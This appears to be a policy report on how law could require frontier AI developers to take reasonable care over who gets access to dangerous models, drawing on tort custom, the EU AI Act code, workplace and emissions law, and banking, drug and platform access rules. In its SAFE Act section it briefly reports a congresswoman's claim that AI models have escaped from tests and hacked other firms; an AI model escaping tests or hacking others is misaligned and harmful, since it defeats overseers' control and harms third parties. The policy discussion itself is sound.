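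A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care will look first at what other developers do. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), named after one of two tugs that were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928. Two of the barges sank in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the captains missed weather forecasts that would have led them to take shelter. The tugs' owners could point out that most of the industry did not supply receivers either.

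Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable. He accepted that common practice in a trade is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that courts must decide in the end. Suitable receivers were cheap and fairly reliable. Practice was also divided, and Hand thought that when some in a trade had found a device necessary, a court could conclude that "they were right, and the others too slack".

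AI companies are divided in this way on most access practices. Anthropic and OpenAI check identities before they give users their most capable hacking models. If a third developer gave similar access to anyone with a credit card, a court could follow Hand and decide that the two leaders were right to check. The third developer couldn't defend itself by showing that most of the industry did the same. Setting the custom wouldn't protect the leaders either, since a court could find that both had been too lax.

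But Hand had an easier case than a judge would have with AI. Everyone understood what a radio did, and the forecasts would clearly have helped. No one has good measurements of how much misuse identity checks prevent, and a developer could call an expert to testify that determined attackers get around them. Industry custom also changes too fast to give much guidance. A developer that gave an ordinary security team direct access to a model like Mythos would have been well out of line with Anthropic's practice in April 2026, but not in October. A court is supposed to judge the decision by what people knew at the time, so it would have to work out, several years later, what the custom was in a particular month.

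Using industry custom as evidence of reasonable care may also discourage companies from adopting stricter precautions. If a developer adopts a stricter check, litigants can later cite it against competitors, and against the developer itself if it drops the check because it didn't work. This effect is probably modest compared with the commercial and reputational reasons for good security, but it is a reason for regulators to let companies try new precautions without treating each one as a new minimum.

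### Who prefers which form

Among the leading developers, Anthropic has given the most evidence of what it prefers. In a 2024 letter on SB 1047, it argued that safety practices were too new for prescriptive enforcement. It wanted developers to choose their own precautions and be held responsible for any catastrophe, with the quality of a company's safety plan counting as evidence of reasonable care. This is fairly close to a general duty. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relays unnamed sources from the news outlet Punchbowl, reports that in the Senate talks Anthropic wanted companies to be required to disclose their risks publicly but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. The same sources said the dispute had put a nearly finished agreement on hold. If this account is accurate, Anthropic objected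 to an enforcement power and not necessarily to the duty of care.

Safety groups tend to want more precision. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders asking that the government, not the companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" (ARI 2026). They seem to mean specific requirements, not open-ended tests. They argued that companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust, and that outsiders could not tell whether developers followed best practices or even their own commitments. A duty of care alone would not satisfy them, because the company would make the first judgement of what is reasonable and might never have to defend it. They make a strong case about who should decide, but they don't address the risk that officials will write the wrong requirement or fail to update it.

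Some people who are wary of regulation also prefer concrete requirements, for a different reason. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) favours relying on each industry's existing laws by default, and doubts that anyone could enforce a ban on self-improving AI without clearly defining it. But he supports specific security requirements for the systems on which companies train models, because much of what they would require is basic good practice. He also thinks developers should not write their own rules, though regulators will need their technical advice. He is sceptical of blanket restrictions on which customers a company may serve, so he might accept a rule on how to check applicants but not one that excluded a whole class of them.

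Other sceptics distrust Congress more than either form of law. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. Lobbyists can seek exceptions to a precise rule, and an exception of five words may be worth millions of dollars to one company. A general duty gives them less text to change, but it moves the important decisions to enforcement officials and settlement talks, where the public sees less of what companies ask for. A legislature could keep the duty general and have an official code describe what will normally satisfy it.

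## Official codes and standards that define best practice

A statute on access could be very short if an official code supplied the details. It might require only that a frontier developer "take reasonable care over who gets access, and on what conditions", and tell an agency to publish a code explaining what that normally involves. The code could then run to fifty pages on identity documents, login methods and stages of release. Changing it might take only a consultation and an official's signature, rather than the vote in the legislature needed to change the statute. Companies would get some of the certainty of a precise rule, and a regulator worried about repeating the FTC's failure in *LabMD* could take the wording of its orders from the code.

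### Four degrees of legal force

Suppose the code recommends checking every user's government ID before giving access to a model with dangerous hacking abilities. A developer checks only payment cards, and a criminal gains access with a stolen card. The legal consequences depend on the force that the statute gives the code.

| Legal force of the code | If the regulator takes the developer to court |
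|---|---|
| Guidance | The regulator must prove that checking only cards was careless. The judge may consult the code or ignore it. |
| Evidence of compliance | A developer that followed the code could use it as a defence. This one can't, but the regulator still has to prove carelessness. |
| Reversed burden of proof | The developer loses unless it proves that its card checks satisfied the duty in another way. |
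| Binding standard | The developer has broken the law, however good its card checks were. |

The more binding a code is, the longer it usually takes to write. A US agency can generally issue guidance without consulting anyone, but before it makes a binding rule it normally has to publish a draft, answer comments and prepare for a lawsuit. A binding code also prevents a company from using a better method that the drafters hadn't thought of.

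### The EU's short duties and long code

The European Union's AI Act already works this way. *Article 55* requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them using state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their hardware secure. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold, has systemic risk. The article doesn't mention who may use a model, so it covers access only through the duty to mitigate risks.

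The details are in a code of practice, which *Article 56* required the Commission's AI Office to help produce by May 2, 2025. Independent experts drafted it, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* reports that the AI Office consulted more than 1,400 stakeholders and published the final version on July 10, two months late because the stakeholders disagreed so much. Companies had a reason to take part because the Commission could have imposed its own common rules if the code had failed.

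The code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to apply "appropriate" safety mitigations. One example it lists is staging access to a model, for instance by "limiting API access to vetted users, gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring", or by not publishing the weights at first. This fairly describes what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview nine months later. But the code does not require staged access, which it lists alongside other examples such as filtering requests and training the model to refuse them. A signatory can open a dangerous model to everyone on the first day without breaking the code if its other mitigations are good enough.

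That defence is harder to make for open weights, although the code states no rule about open releases. The chapter requires mitigations to hold up under attack, including attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, and requires developers to consider how they release the model. A developer that publishes weights can't rely on filters it no longer controls, so it would have to show either that the model is not very dangerous or that its safeguards survive tampering.

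The chapter also addresses too little access, a problem the American framework laws mostly ignore. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and to publish the criteria for choosing evaluators. Models that are no riskier than ones already shown to be safe are exempt. The meaning of "adequate" is very much open to dispute, but rejected evaluators can at least cite the published criteria.

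### Signing the code or refusing

Signing the code is voluntary. The signatories that the Commission listed in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) describes the code as the subject of "heated discussions".

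A signatory may rely on the code to show that it meets its duties under Article 55. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said it would focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code, and that it might count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. It makes a similar promise about enforcement to signatories of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

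A company that doesn't sign still has the same duties. Under Article 55, it "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are adequate. The guidelines suggest that the company compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps. According to the guidelines, it may also get more requests for information. So Meta is still expected to explain how its measures differ from the code's, even though it rejected the code. In practice, this is close to reversing the burden of proof for companies that don't sign.

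The act treats the code as temporary. Once European standards bodies publish a suitable "harmonised standard", companies that follow it will get a formal presumption of compliance, which is stronger than being allowed to rely on the code. But standards bodies are slow. In June 2026 the EU had to postpone other parts of the act so that the necessary standards would be ready, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A legislature that makes a duty depend on a future standard may be unable to apply the duty on time.

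### Three older designs

Britain's workplace safety law reverses the burden of proof more clearly. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, can issue approved codes of practice with a minister's consent. Under section 17, ignoring a code is not an offence in itself. But if a prosecutor proves that an employer departed from a relevant part of the code, the court must treat the breach as proved unless it is satisfied that the employer complied with the law in some other way.

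Under such a rule, an AI developer could replace identity documents with something better but would have to convince a judge that the replacement was good enough. This seems sensible for practices that are reasonably settled but still improving. The act sets no timetable for revising codes, and some last a long time. The 2000 edition of the code on legionella bacteria in water systems was not replaced until 2013.

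A 1992 Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulation for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals is the nearest thing in American law to an order to follow best practice. It requires the employer to "document that equipment complies with recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". The regulation doesn't list these practices, so plants mostly look to standards from private bodies such as the American Petroleum Institute and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. These bodies generally revise or reconfirm each standard at least every five years, which means that plants' legal duties can change without an amendment to the regulation.

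OSHA can require companies to follow "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" because engineers have been writing standards for boilers and pressure vessels for more than a century. People still disagree about how much the phrase requires. Private standards distinguish between what an operator "shall" do and what it "should" do. In 2015 OSHA told its inspectors to treat some departures from a "should" as suspect, industry groups sued, and OSHA softened the guidance the next year. AI has no comparable stock of standards. If Congress borrowed OSHA's phrase for access to AI models, the phrase would probably cover identity checks and secure logins, and companies would litigate over nearly everything else.

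The EU's industrial emissions law uses the term "best available techniques". "Best" means most effective in achieving a high general level of environmental protection, and "available" means that the technique is economically and technically viable for the industry. Governments, companies and environmental groups exchange information about what plants can achieve. The European Commission then adopts conclusions, which "shall be the reference for setting the permit conditions" for each plant. Officials can allow weaker limits where the cost of stricter ones would be disproportionate to the benefit.

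An access law could copy this definition by requiring "the most effective method that a developer can use at reasonable cost." That wording is much harder than "best practice" to interpret as the least demanding option. The difficulty is finding out which method is most effective, because inspectors can't measure the misuse that an identity check prevents the way they can measure what comes out of a chimney.

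The emissions law is also slow to update. The EU aims to revise its reference documents at least every eight years, and plants then have up to four years to comply with new conclusions. A plant could therefore lawfully follow twelve-year-old advice, which may be tolerable for a cement kiln but would be useless for a frontier model.

### Standards set by government

The SAFE AI Act would give the government much more control over the standards than any US law now in force. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs objected that AI developers still set their own rules even though their models have escaped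 from tests and hacked other firms.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Because these requirements cover the models and how companies develop them, rather than who gets access to them, the sponsors would do well to name access explicitly in the bill. Beyer says the sponsors are still asking experts for comments.

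The government would also need people who could write and apply such standards. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, warns that a requirement to test models before release binds companies only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. SAFE would have the same limitation, perhaps to a greater degree, because CAISI would have to decide what counts as safe as well as run tests.

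California seems to be moving in the same direction. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the state's November 2026 recommendations call for baseline standards set by the state. This is a notable shift, since California pioneered letting developers write their own frameworks, but the legislature hasn't yet acted on the recommendations.

### Rulemaking and the pace of releases

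Hashim and colleagues consider timing the biggest problem with SAFE. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028.

Anthropic's staged release went from a few dozen chosen organisations in April 2026 to open applications in October. If Congress had passed a law with an 18-month delay on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it would take effect in October 2027, a year after the most important decisions about who should have such a model.

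The FRONTIER Act's timetable is faster. In the same example, its 180 days for writing minimum requirements would have run from April to October, so officials would have finished just as Anthropic opened applications. A yearly review is reasonable for deciding whether to check identities, but it is too slow for login methods, which Anthropic is changing within months.

Not every part of an access code has to change quickly. The requirement to know who is using a dangerous model is unlikely to go out of date, so a statute could safely include it. A code could define adequate proof of identity by the result required ("a method that a forged document alone will not defeat") instead of by a technology. The details most likely to change, such as which login devices are acceptable, could go in an annex that officials can amend at short notice. To prevent abuse of this power, an urgent amendment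 could expire after six months unless the agency had consulted on it by then.

Slow updates do more harm when a code is binding, because companies must keep using an outdated method. If the burden of proof is reversed instead, a company can switch to a better method and defend it. But a code can also become too weak. Suppose fraudsters learn to defeat the recommended check, and the developer knows this but the code hasn't changed. If following the code is a complete defence, the developer has no legal reason to act. It would be safer to treat compliance as strong evidence of reasonable care, which a regulator could rebut by proving that the developer knew the check had stopped working.

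### Who writes the code

A code on access to frontier models would depend heavily on a few companies, because they have most of the experience. Anthropic and OpenAI know which applicants lie and which filters annoy honest users. They also have something to gain from the code's wording. If it copied their vetting programmes, they would already comply, and a smaller rival would have to build a similar system from nothing. A code on open weights would be even more sensitive, because companies that sell hosted access would benefit from rules against free downloads, while Meta and NVIDIA, which favour open weights, have the opposite interest.

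Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and read as though business interests had won out over safety. In Europe, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained in 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members of the committee drafting AI standards, and that large developers had privileged access to the people writing the code of practice.

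It is hard to tell the industry's influence from its expertise, though. CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI and found that the modest US state bills, which mirrored what the industry already did, had become law while the strictest had failed. This could mean that the industry had captured legislators, or that legislators sensibly preferred measures they knew companies could carry out. Meta's refusal to sign the EU code suggests that developers did not get everything they wanted.

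The agency could adopt some safeguards at fairly low cost, such as appointing drafters who don't work for developers, publishing every company's comments, and paying for small firms and independent researchers to take part. Rejected applicants should also be represented, since they are most likely to know when a vetting rule is unfair. Article 56 allows civil society and academics to "support" the drafting process but doesn't guarantee them influence.

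### Handing the job to private bodies

A legislature that lets private experts define best practice, as OSHA in effect does, runs a constitutional risk in the United States. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for the whole industry. The justices objected to giving some companies power over their competitors. A statute that made every developer obey whatever a consortium of frontier labs agreed would have much the same defect.

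The risk is much smaller if a government agency makes the final decision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculated the amounts, because the Federal Communications Commission kept control. An expert body could likewise draft an access code if the commerce secretary reviewed it and could reject it.

Writing a private standard into a regulation makes updating slower, because a federal agency can adopt only the edition it has examined, and later editions have no effect until the agency acts again. OSHA's general phrase about good engineering practice avoids this problem but leaves companies to argue about which documents count. Private bodies also often charge for their standards. A standard that people must follow by law should be free to read, especially for applicants trying to find out why a developer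 refused them.

Another proposal is for government to license private verifiers to judge whether each developer's safeguards are adequate. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He wants verifiers to compete and be accountable for real-world outcomes. Verifiers could adapt faster than an agency, but they would then be deciding what best practice means. A developer choosing between them would also be tempted to pick the most lenient, so government would still have to set a minimum standard for all of them.

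### Safe harbours that borrow another code

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it takes specified steps. This gives companies a strong reason to follow a code, but the value of the safe harbour depends on the quality of the code and the conditions attached. The Illinois General Assembly's bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, is an example of how those conditions can go wrong.

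The bill would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it published a safety protocol, followed it until the model's release, and published a report on the model. It defined critical harms as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in cases involving weapons of mass destruction or a model acting without meaningful human intervention. The protection would have covered harm a developer caused through carelessness, but not harm it caused intentionally or recklessly.

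Under SB 3444, a developer with a broadly similar safety protocol would count as having met the conditions if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, or if it signed an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation.

If Illinois accepts another government's code, it doesn't have to write its own, and a developer that operates in both places doesn't have to prepare two sets of documents. But the bill required a developer only to *agree* to be bound by the code, not to comply with it. A company could have signed the EU code, ignored part of it, and still claimed protection in an Illinois court. Similarly, the federal shortcut required a developer to allow evaluations but not to pass them. A judge might still have held a reckless developer liable, but its lawyers could have argued against liability by citing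 the bill's statement that the developer "shall be deemed to have complied."

Neither shortcut would have made developers careful about granting access. The EU code only suggests vetting users, so a developer could have followed it, given access to anyone with a credit card, and kept its protection from liability in Illinois. The bill also didn't specify whether it meant the EU code as it stood or as later amended. If it meant the amended code, EU officials could have changed the conditions for liability in Illinois. Illinois approved a different bill, SB 315, which CSIS says requires outside evaluation.

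The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", would give a developer's other obligations consequences. A narrower safe harbour, covering only the practice that the code describes, could still be worthwhile. A developer that checked identities as the code describes would have a defence against the claim that it should have checked them differently, but no defence for ignoring signs of misuse afterwards. The safe harbour should name a dated edition of the code and require the developer to prove that it followed that edition.

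## What other laws on controlled access have achieved

Several older laws make private companies control who receives something risky or valuable. US banks must find out who their customers are, drug makers must sometimes limit who can prescribe or take a medicine, and the largest online platforms in Europe must give data to certain researchers. Studies of how well some of these controls work have found mixed results.

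### Identity checks in US banks

US banking law combines a short list of precise requirements with a general standard. eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires a bank to have a written identification programme. Before it opens an account, the bank must collect the customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth. It must then check enough to "form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". The bank chooses its methods according to the risks of its accounts and customers. It can inspect a passport, compare the details with a credit agency's records, or do both, but it must set out in the programme which it will do and when.

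The programme must also cover failed checks by describing when the bank will refuse an account, what a customer can do while the checks continue, when the bank will close the account, and when it will report the customer to the authorities. The bank keeps the identifying information for five years after the account closes. None of the AI framework laws requires anything this specific from developers.

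Government examiners then assess whether the bank complies. Their manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, says that minor weaknesses and technical violations alone don't make a programme inadequate. A bank doesn't have to confirm every detail, although the manual encourages it to look at more than one document because forgeries are easy to get. So a bank that accepts one convincing forgery has not necessarily broken the law. Examiners would ask whether its procedures were good enough to support a reasonable belief about the customer's identity, which is more useful than asking whether it "vetted" the customer.

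Regulators may soon become more lenient. In April, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that runs these rules, proposed separating the design of a bank's anti-money-laundering programme from its daily operation (FinCEN, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). If the design met the requirements, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action only over a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. This would let banks spend less effort on low-risk customers. This approach would be a poor model for access to the most dangerous AI systems, where letting in one wrong customer might cause serious harm.

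Governments can also put identity rules to new uses. In May 2026 the White House's executive order *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026) told regulators to consider stronger identification rules. In November FinCEN proposed to confirm that banks may ask about the immigration status of their business customers' owners when other risk factors justify it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) warns banks that Congress, the states or a later administration may scrutinise their reasons for asking. A statute on AI access should probably limit what personal information the government can make developers collect.

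It is hard to tell from official figures how well the bank rule works. FinCEN's *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity* counts about 1.6 million suspicious-activity reports in 2021 that involved some abuse of identity, or 42% of all the reports it examined. They covered $212 billion, including some payments that never went through. The reports show that people constantly try to defeat the checks and that financial institutions notice many of the attempts, but not how many attempts go unnoticed.

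### The shell-company experiment

Researchers can test whether firms follow rules by posing as customers. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2015), in *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law*, did this with firms that set up companies for other people. A shell company has no real business, but it can own property and hold bank accounts. If nobody records its true owner, investigators may be unable to trace money that passes through it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, therefore wants firms that set up companies to identify the owners.

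The researchers invented 21 consultants and, in their names, emailed firms around the world to ask them to set up a company, how much it would cost, and what identity documents the firm would need. They randomly varied the consultant's nationality and what the email mentioned. They counted a firm as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a photo ID, and as partly compliant if it would accept an uncertified one.

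*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first round, in 2010 and 2011, involved 7,146 approaches to almost 3,800 firms. About 60% got no reply. Of the firms that did reply, 22% were willing to form a company without any identification. A customer would have to approach about 10 firms in the rich countries of the OECD to get an untraceable company, but more than 25 in offshore tax havens. Most American firms didn't reply, but over 40% of the replies offered a company with no questions about identity.

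The table shows what happened to different kinds of customer, using figures from Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*.

| Firms approached | What the email suggested | No reply | Offered a company without ID | Asked for certified ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the US | Ordinary, low-risk customer | 44.9% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| Outside the US | Risk of corruption | 53.6% | 8.9% | 15.2% |
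| Outside the US | Risk of terrorist financing | 58.1% | 5.4% | 15.3% |
| Outside the US | Customer cites the FATF rule | 48.6% | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| In the US | Ordinary, low-risk customer | 72.6% | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| In the US | Customer cites the tax authority (IRS) | 79.9% | 7.6% | 0.4% |

Firms were supposed to examine risky customers more closely, but they ignored more of them and asked fewer for certified identification. A customer who seemed likely to be corrupt could get an anonymous company about as easily as anyone else. Telling firms about the international rule made no clear difference, but mentioning the IRS reduced anonymous offers from American firms by about a third. This suggests that firms care more about an authority that can punish them than about a standard, although mentioning the IRS still didn't get them to ask for certified documents.

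The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their rules on company ownership. They received an anonymous offer from 10% of approaches, compared with 8.7% a decade earlier. Because the two rounds used different pools of firms, Findley and colleagues are cautious about whether the problem had got worse, but there was no sign of improvement. They point out that some new laws require owners to declare themselves on a public register but don't require proof, which allows false entries such as the British register's listing of a "Mr Jesus Christ" resident in "Heaven".

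The experiment does not show that identity rules achieve nothing. Many countries did not regulate company-formation firms at all, so it partly measured what happens when countries do not write an international standard into their own law. In the first round, firms tended to comply more in places with stricter laws on paper, though strictness explained only about 17% of the variation. Some firms that offered a company by email might also have asked for documents before forming it.

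Banks are a better test of a legal duty because governments do regulate them. In a follow-up, the researchers set up twelve real shell companies and requested accounts from about 5,000 banks. The summary in *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) concludes that "these rules don't work", because banks made little or no distinction between high-risk and low-risk customers. The abstract in *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman) is milder: it calls banks "moderately responsive to risk" and reports small effects.

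ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports early results showing that banks tended to accept or reject risky customers outright instead of investigating them. In about a third of the replies that asked for documents, banks did not specify that the documents had to identify the true owner. The researchers suspect that banks follow fixed routines. If so, a legal duty can get companies to collect documents fairly reliably, but it is much harder to get them to adjust their checks to the risk, which matters most for access to AI.

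### Restricted medicines

A US drug company may have to run its own access programme to sell a medicine. Since 2007, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) where one is necessary "to ensure that the benefits of the drug outweigh the risks". The company drafts the programme, the FDA approves it or asks for changes, and the company must report at intervals on how well it is working. This resembles an AI framework law, except that the government must approve the company's rules.

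*Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* counts 63 drugs or drug classes with a REMS in May 2023. All but a few had practical restrictions, which can include doctor training, pharmacy certification, patient registers, and tests that patients must take before they get the drug.

The best-studied example covers fast-acting fentanyl products, such as lozenges and sprays that patients absorb through the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them only for sudden pain in cancer patients who already take other opioids regularly and have developed a tolerance. The dose can kill someone without that tolerance. From March 2012, doctors, pharmacies, distributors and patients had to enrol in an access programme. Doctors and pharmacists had to complete training, patients had to sign an agreement, and distributors could ship only to enrolled pharmacies.

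*Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) examined 99,601 prescriptions for transmucosal fentanyl filled through Medicare's drug insurance from 2010 to 2014. Prescribing of these drugs fell by 27% when the programme began, while opioid prescribing in general did not fall. About a year later, fentanyl prescribing started to rise again, and it eventually returned to its old level. The number of doctors prescribing the drugs stayed down, so those doctors must have been prescribing more each.

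The programme's effect on unsuitable prescribing differed between two groups of patients. Before the programme, about 30% of first prescriptions went to people with no known opioid tolerance. That share fell by more than a fifth when the programme began and kept falling, which was a success because these patients were in the most danger. But over the whole period, 72% of prescriptions went to patients with no cancer diagnosis that year, and the main analysis found no significant change in that share after the programme started. Many doctors prescribed the drug to patients it was not meant for, even though they had taken the training and knew its intended use.

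The study covers only Medicare patients, and it can't show whether the programme caused the changes or why prescribing rose again. One likely contributor to the rise is Insys, which launched a fentanyl spray in 2012. In 2019, a jury convicted Insys executives of a scheme to bribe doctors to prescribe the spray. Insys had a strong reason to sell more, yet it had been helping to run a programme meant to keep sales within safe limits. The FDA only required doctors to document a patient's tolerance with each outpatient prescription under changes it approved in December 2020, more than eight years after the programme began.

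These programmes have always been hard to assess. *Adaptation for Regulatory Application* (Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato, 2020) cites FDA draft guidance from 2019 that still encouraged "novel methods" for assessing them.

Two parts of the law on medicines would be worth copying. First, a REMS may not be "unduly burdensome on patient access to the drug", so the FDA has to consider people who need the medicine as well as those it could harm. Second, a 2019 law lets makers of cheaper generic versions sue for the samples of the original drug that they need for testing. Congress passed it after some brand-name companies used the restrictions against these rivals, citing their safety programmes as a reason not to sell any samples. An AI developer could similarly refuse a competitor access in the name of safety, so an access duty would need some way for the competitor to challenge the decision.

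### A duty to give researchers access

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to grant access rather than restrict it. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Before the act, researchers depended on whatever the platforms chose to offer, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. The regulator has a large role because many of the platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

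ANCOM's *Researchers’ access to data* describes two ways for researchers to get data from platforms. Researchers who want only public data apply directly to the platform. For other data, a national regulator must first approve them as "vetted researchers". They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and need it to study risks to society, and promise to publish their results free of charge. The regulator then sends the platform a reasoned request, and the platform must provide access within the period stated.

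A platform can ask the regulator to amend the request only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must object within 15 days and suggest an alternative. The platform therefore can't turn researchers away just because it dislikes their project, and the regulator decides whether its objection is valid.

It has taken a long time to get this working. The act became law in 2022, but the second route needed detailed rules, which the Commission adopted in July 2025. National regulators started assessing applications that October, according to Medienrat (2025), the media regulator for Belgium's German-speaking community. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *EU’s platform data-access system enters crucial test phase* that they were still on the first wave of applications in February 2026. Some applicants have already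 been rejected, including Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), who describe their experience in *If at first you don’t succeed* to help others prepare. Commission officials met platforms in May to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

Researchers who took part in an 18-month pilot with the Commission and national regulators warned in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) that significant barriers remained in practice. It is too early to measure whether the act has produced better research. But the Commission has shown it will enforce the simpler route, which gives researchers access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the act, including obstructing that access.

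### The cloud proposal of January 2024

The US government has tried once to apply bank-style identification to computing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing power over the internet. Each company would have needed a written programme for verifying foreign customers, with records of their names, addresses, payment sources, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses. It would have had to certify the programme to Commerce every year, make sure its foreign resellers ran one too, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that might help with cyberattacks.

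A company could seek an exemption from the identification rules by showing that it followed security best practices to prevent abuse. This lets companies choose between specific checks and a broader programme that officials accept as good enough.

Commerce took comments until April 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the Biden order behind the AI reporting requirement. The identity checks rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, but no final rule appears to have followed, so there are no results to measure. The main lesson is the risk of basing an access duty on executive orders, which a new president can cancel in a day.

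The proposal was also difficult in practice because it covered only foreign customers, and a provider can't know who is foreign without checking everyone to some extent. Anthropic had the same problem with the export letter of June 2026.

### Which lessons apply to AI models

The bank rule fits hosted models best, because a developer, like a bank, can monitor accounts and close them. A law could copy the rule's structure fairly closely, with a fixed list of information to collect, a general standard for verifying it, and written procedures for when verification fails. But while a bank mainly needs to know who the customer is, an AI developer also needs some idea of what the customer will do with the model, and the rule offers little help with that.

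The shell-company results also bear directly on AI, because developers that accept a business registration as evidence, as Anthropic does from some smaller security firms, are partly relying on the firms that set up companies. If one approach in ten to those firms produces an anonymous company, a registration proves very little about the people behind it. The duty should therefore require developers to identify the people who control an organisation before giving it access to a dangerous model.

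Resale is harder to deal with. A US bank can rely on another institution's identity checks only if that institution is federally regulated and certifies every year, under contract, that it has done the work. When a bank hires any other outside firm to check customers, FFIEC holds the bank responsible for the result. An access duty could apply the same terms to cloud companies that sell a developer's models and to contractors that inspect applicants' documents. Those terms wouldn't stop resellers who pretend to be ordinary customers. Banks have a similar problem with "money mules", who move criminals' money through accounts in their own names. Mules pass the identity check because their identities are real, so only monitoring afterwards is likely to reveal them.

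In the fentanyl study, fewer doctors prescribed the drug after the restrictions began, but those who did prescribed more each. The total number of enrolled doctors would not have revealed this. A regulator that counted only how many customers an AI developer had vetted could similarly miss a few customers responsible for most of the dangerous use. The study was possible only because Medicare recorded each prescription along with the patient's diagnoses. No comparable records exist for AI, so lawmakers who want evidence of a law's effects should require developers to keep records of refusals, approvals and confirmed misuse in a form that outside researchers can analyse.

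Some of these failures may be less likely with AI. Thousands of firms set up companies for clients, and many of these firms are small and unregulated. Only a few developers make frontier models, so a government could examine all of them regularly.

These laws are least useful for open weights. A bank can freeze an account and a drug company can stop shipping, but a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The nearest precedent is in the EU's rules on data access for researchers, under which a platform can have researchers work on sensitive data inside a secure system instead of sending them a copy. That would suit an outside evaluator who needs to examine a model's weights, but it wouldn't help a developer who wants to release them to the public.

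The older laws also had much more time than a law on AI models would have. The FDA took more than eight years to tighten the fentanyl programme, and European researchers waited more than three years for regulators to start considering their applications. But a basic duty to identify customers can last, since most of the information US banks must collect from customers has been the same since 2003.

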